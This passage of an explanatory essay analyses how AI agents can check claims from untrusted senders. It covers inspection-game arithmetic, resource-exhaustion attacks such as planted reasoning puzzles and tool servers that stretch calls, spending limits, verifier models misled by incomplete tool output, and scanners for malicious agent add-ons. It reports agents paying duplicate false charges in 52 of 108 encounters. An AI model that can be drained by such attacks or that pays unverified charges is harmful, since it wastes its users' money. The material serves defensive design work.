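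A checking rule is harder to evade if it considers consequences as well as suspicion. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 claims have a possible loss of 20 each and the other 100 have a possible loss of 320 each. Five well-written lies among the large claims would lose the agent 1,600. Checking all 100 large claims costs 100 and, if the checks are perfect, exposes all five lies. If the sender moves the lies to the small claims, they do only 100 of damage. Better wording can't make a large payment small; the sender would have to split it. The drawback is that the agent uses most of its checks on large claims that are true.

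The agent must judge the possible loss by looking at the action itself, because a sender might describe an irreversible payment as refundable. In Mohammadi's design, a trusted program outside the model classifies each action. If the program can't identify an action, it chooses whichever type fits and has the largest possible loss.

An average error rate can also hide a targeted attack. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examined limits on errors in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, a system with an overall limit of 10% had violations in 2.9% of fields, but it let through every field the attacker had targeted. With a separate limit for each field, it let none of them through. An agent that pays bills therefore needs a much stricter limit for account numbers than for payment descriptions.

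### Using up the checking budget

If an agent checks five of every 100 claims at random, it has only a 5% chance of checking any particular false claim. With the payoffs of the inspection game (a gain of 20 for an accepted lie and a penalty of 30 for an exposed one), a lie earns the sender 17.5 on average. Random checks work better against a campaign of many false claims. If 20 of the 100 claims are false, the agent has a 68% chance of checking at least one of them.

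A sender can lower the 5% chance that a given claim is checked by adding harmless claims. Adding 900 lowers it to 0.5%. A sender can also make the agent waste its budget for checks. If the agent has $0.10 to spend on checks at $0.02 each, and a web page leads it to spend $0.08 on pointless reasoning, it can afford one check instead of five.

Researchers have measured several ways to make agents waste resources. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) added laborious side problems to pages that models read while answering questions. The models worked through these problems in their reasoning, which users seldom see, and then answered the original question much as before. Across nine models and five kinds of question, they used about 1.4 to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. The highest figure came from OpenAI's o1 on one set of questions, where its accuracy stayed at 100%. Three coding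 agents used 1.1 to 12.7 times as many, and their programs still passed every test.

Newer models were not more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Some of the difference may be because newer models reason more about everything.

Tools can make an agent waste even more tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tool servers to stretch a simple request over many calls before returning the correct result. In the worst case, a model wrote 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. Tasks still mostly succeeded: with one Llama model, the attack worked and the answer was right 96.2% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. Monitoring only the final answers would therefore reveal very little of the attack.

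Long outputs from a tool do further damage because an agent usually rereads them at every later step. If each of N calls returns T tokens and the agent keeps them all, rereading adds

N(N − 1)T / 2

tokens. With returns of 1,000 tokens, that is 45,000 tokens for ten calls and 190,000 for twenty. In experiments by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, sessions with a malicious tool cost up to $3.40, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025.

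These experiments measured wasted resources, not how many false claims an agent accepts once it has little left for checking. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also finds little analysis of how resource use spreads across an agent's components. An agent with one shared budget would probably check less, but a developer can avoid the question by reserving money for checks and preventing incoming pages and tools from using it up.

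Spending limits work, but crude ones also stop legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 long tasks. It completed 13 with a fixed limit of $0.10 and 22 with a limit that rose whenever a separate program verified progress. When they deleted old tool outputs to save money, agents succeeded only 2 times in 12 on tasks that depended on those outputs, compared with 10 or 11 when the system kept short summaries instead. Attackers who know the limits can stay just below some of them, but in seven simulated sessions designed to do this, total spending never exceeded $0.105 before the system stopped it.

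Cleaning the incoming text is harder. Kumar and colleagues tried three products that detect malicious instructions, and none flagged the planted problems. They also had another model remove irrelevant material. This stopped the extra reasoning when the attacker had woven the problem into the page, but it roughly halved accuracy because it removed information the agent needed.

The agent can limit how many claims it considers from each sender to keep one sender from flooding it. Suppose 20 senders make five claims each and one of them adds 900 more. A limit of five per sender brings the total back to 100 and the chance of a check back to 5%. But the sender could open 180 new accounts and make five claims from each. The agent can prevent this by considering only answers to questions it has asked. It would then miss useful unsolicited news, such as a supplier's warning that a product is unsafe,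 so a developer should probably leave a separate, strictly limited channel for such messages.

Human reviewers have limited attention as well. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that people who receive too many approval requests may approve them without reading. It also warns about systems that approve a request automatically if nobody responds in time. The paper gives no measurements, but rejecting unanswered requests is an easy precaution wherever a delay does little harm.

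### When the sender controls the check

All the defences above rely on a sound check, and calling the number printed in a fraudulent email isn't one. Often the agent can't be sure who controls a number. Suppose that in a share h of frauds the fraudster controls the number and always confirms the claim, and that the call is otherwise 95% reliable. A fraudulent claim then passes with probability h + 0.05(1 − h), and Bayes' rule gives the following values of p after a confirmation.

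| Share of frauds in which the fraudster controls the number | p after a confirmation | Should the agent pay $40,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | Yes |
| 10% | 0.8% | Yes |
| 20% | 1.3% | No |
| 50% | 2.8% | No |
| 100% | 5.2% | No |

Paying makes sense only if p is below 1.25%, so the call is useless for this invoice once fraudsters control the phone number in about 19% of frauds. If they always control it, a confirmation raises p slightly above the original 5%, because every fraudster confirms while a few genuine suppliers fail to.

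A check can fail in the same way with no dishonest sender. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies an AI research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The assistant's tools worked correctly, but the code that turned their results into text for the model left out important facts. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool returned the first 20 of 4,772 matches, and the text said "Found 20 document(s)". If the assistant answers that there are 20, a second model that checks the answer against this text will find it correct.

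Jeffries took 40 tool results and presented each in two versions, one with the faulty wording and one with the missing facts added. Three models answered questions from each version. Separately, three models acted as verifiers and judged whether the tool's text supported a deliberately false answer Jeffries had written.

| What the faulty text left out | Agents making unsupported claims, faulty text | Agents making unsupported claims, repaired text | Verifiers accepting a false answer, faulty text | Verifiers accepting a false answer, repaired text |
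|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| How many results it had omitted | 62% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Which numbering system an identifier used | 100% | 94% | 60% | 47% |

For the first three faults, the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times when given the faulty text and rejected it all 90 times when given the repaired text. They could detect the errors, but the faulty text contained no sign of them. Adding such a verifier would have increased confidence in the answers without making them more reliable.

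Asking verifiers whether an answer was correct, instead of whether it was supported, did not help on its own. Jeffries gave verifiers 46 false answers that agents had written. The verifiers accepted 96% when asked whether the answers were supported and 98% when asked whether they were correct. When they also had the missing facts, they still accepted 61% as supported, but none as correct. A verifier therefore needs both evidence from outside the tool's text and instructions to use it.

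Clearer wording did not fix the fourth fault. Agents kept using document numbers as scanned-page numbers even after the text labelled them. Nearly every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item, so the system would return the wrong page without an error. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference between the two numbering systems.

Jeffries chose the cases from known faults, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are. The agents also had to answer from a single output, whereas a deployed agent could search again. The repaired text included some instructions as well as the missing facts. But the faults extend beyond one archive. Coding agents given a short prompt to compare each formatter with the code behind it also found faults in OpenClaw and Hermes, two widely used open-source agent systems. Such an audit takes little effort,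 but it helps only when the developer can see the tool's code. Someone who runs a remote tool could leave out the same facts on purpose.

The best defence is a check through a channel that the sender can't influence, such as the phone number in last year's contract. But if one genuine supplier in ten has also changed its phone number, then for every 400 emails the agent will hold about 36 payments that it would otherwise have made, and lose about $18,000 by holding them, on top of the cost of the calls.

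Sometimes the agent already has independent evidence and fails to use it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, some sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought. The agent's own receipts would have shown the first payment, but agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine it received.

Refusing a false charge can cost more at the time than paying it. In one task, Sonnet paid a seller another $0.001 for a data sheet, while Opus refused and bought the sheet elsewhere for $0.010. Sonnet spent less but failed the test, which Opus passed. Refusing makes financial sense only if paying would encourage more false charges.

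Using several checkers does not guarantee good checking. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses three scanners that look for malicious add-ons for AI agents. Across 67,453 versions of these add-ons, all three scanners flagged only 0.69% of those that any of them flagged, and 81.9% of the warnings came from one scanner alone. The scanners may be finding different dangers or raising different false alarms. Blocking an add-on only when all three flag it would mean ignoring nearly every warning, while blocking it on any warning could reject many harmless add-ons.

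### How far randomness helps

Random checks remove the safe zones below a stakes threshold and behind careful wording, because the sender no longer knows which claims will escape. They deter lying only if they expose enough lies. Suppose the agent checks a share q of claims, and a check exposes a lie with probability s. A lie then earns the sender (1 − qs)g − qsf on average, where g is the gain from an accepted lie and f the penalty for an exposed one. If checks never penalise honest senders, lying stops paying when

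qs > g / (g + f)

With g = 20, the agent has to check more than the following share of claims.

| Chance that a check exposes a lie | f = 0 | f = 30 | f = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No rate deters | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | No rate deters | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | No rate deters | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | No rate deters | No rate deters | 50% |
| 0% | No rate deters | No rate deters | No rate deters |

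In this table, an agent that can check only five of every 100 claims deters nobody, even if it hides which ones it will check. Checking more claims deters lying only if the checks are reliable and the sender has something to lose, unlike someone who publishes an anonymous web page. If the sender controls the check, the agent won't expose any lies even by checking every claim. It then has to find another source of evidence, keep the amounts small or decline.
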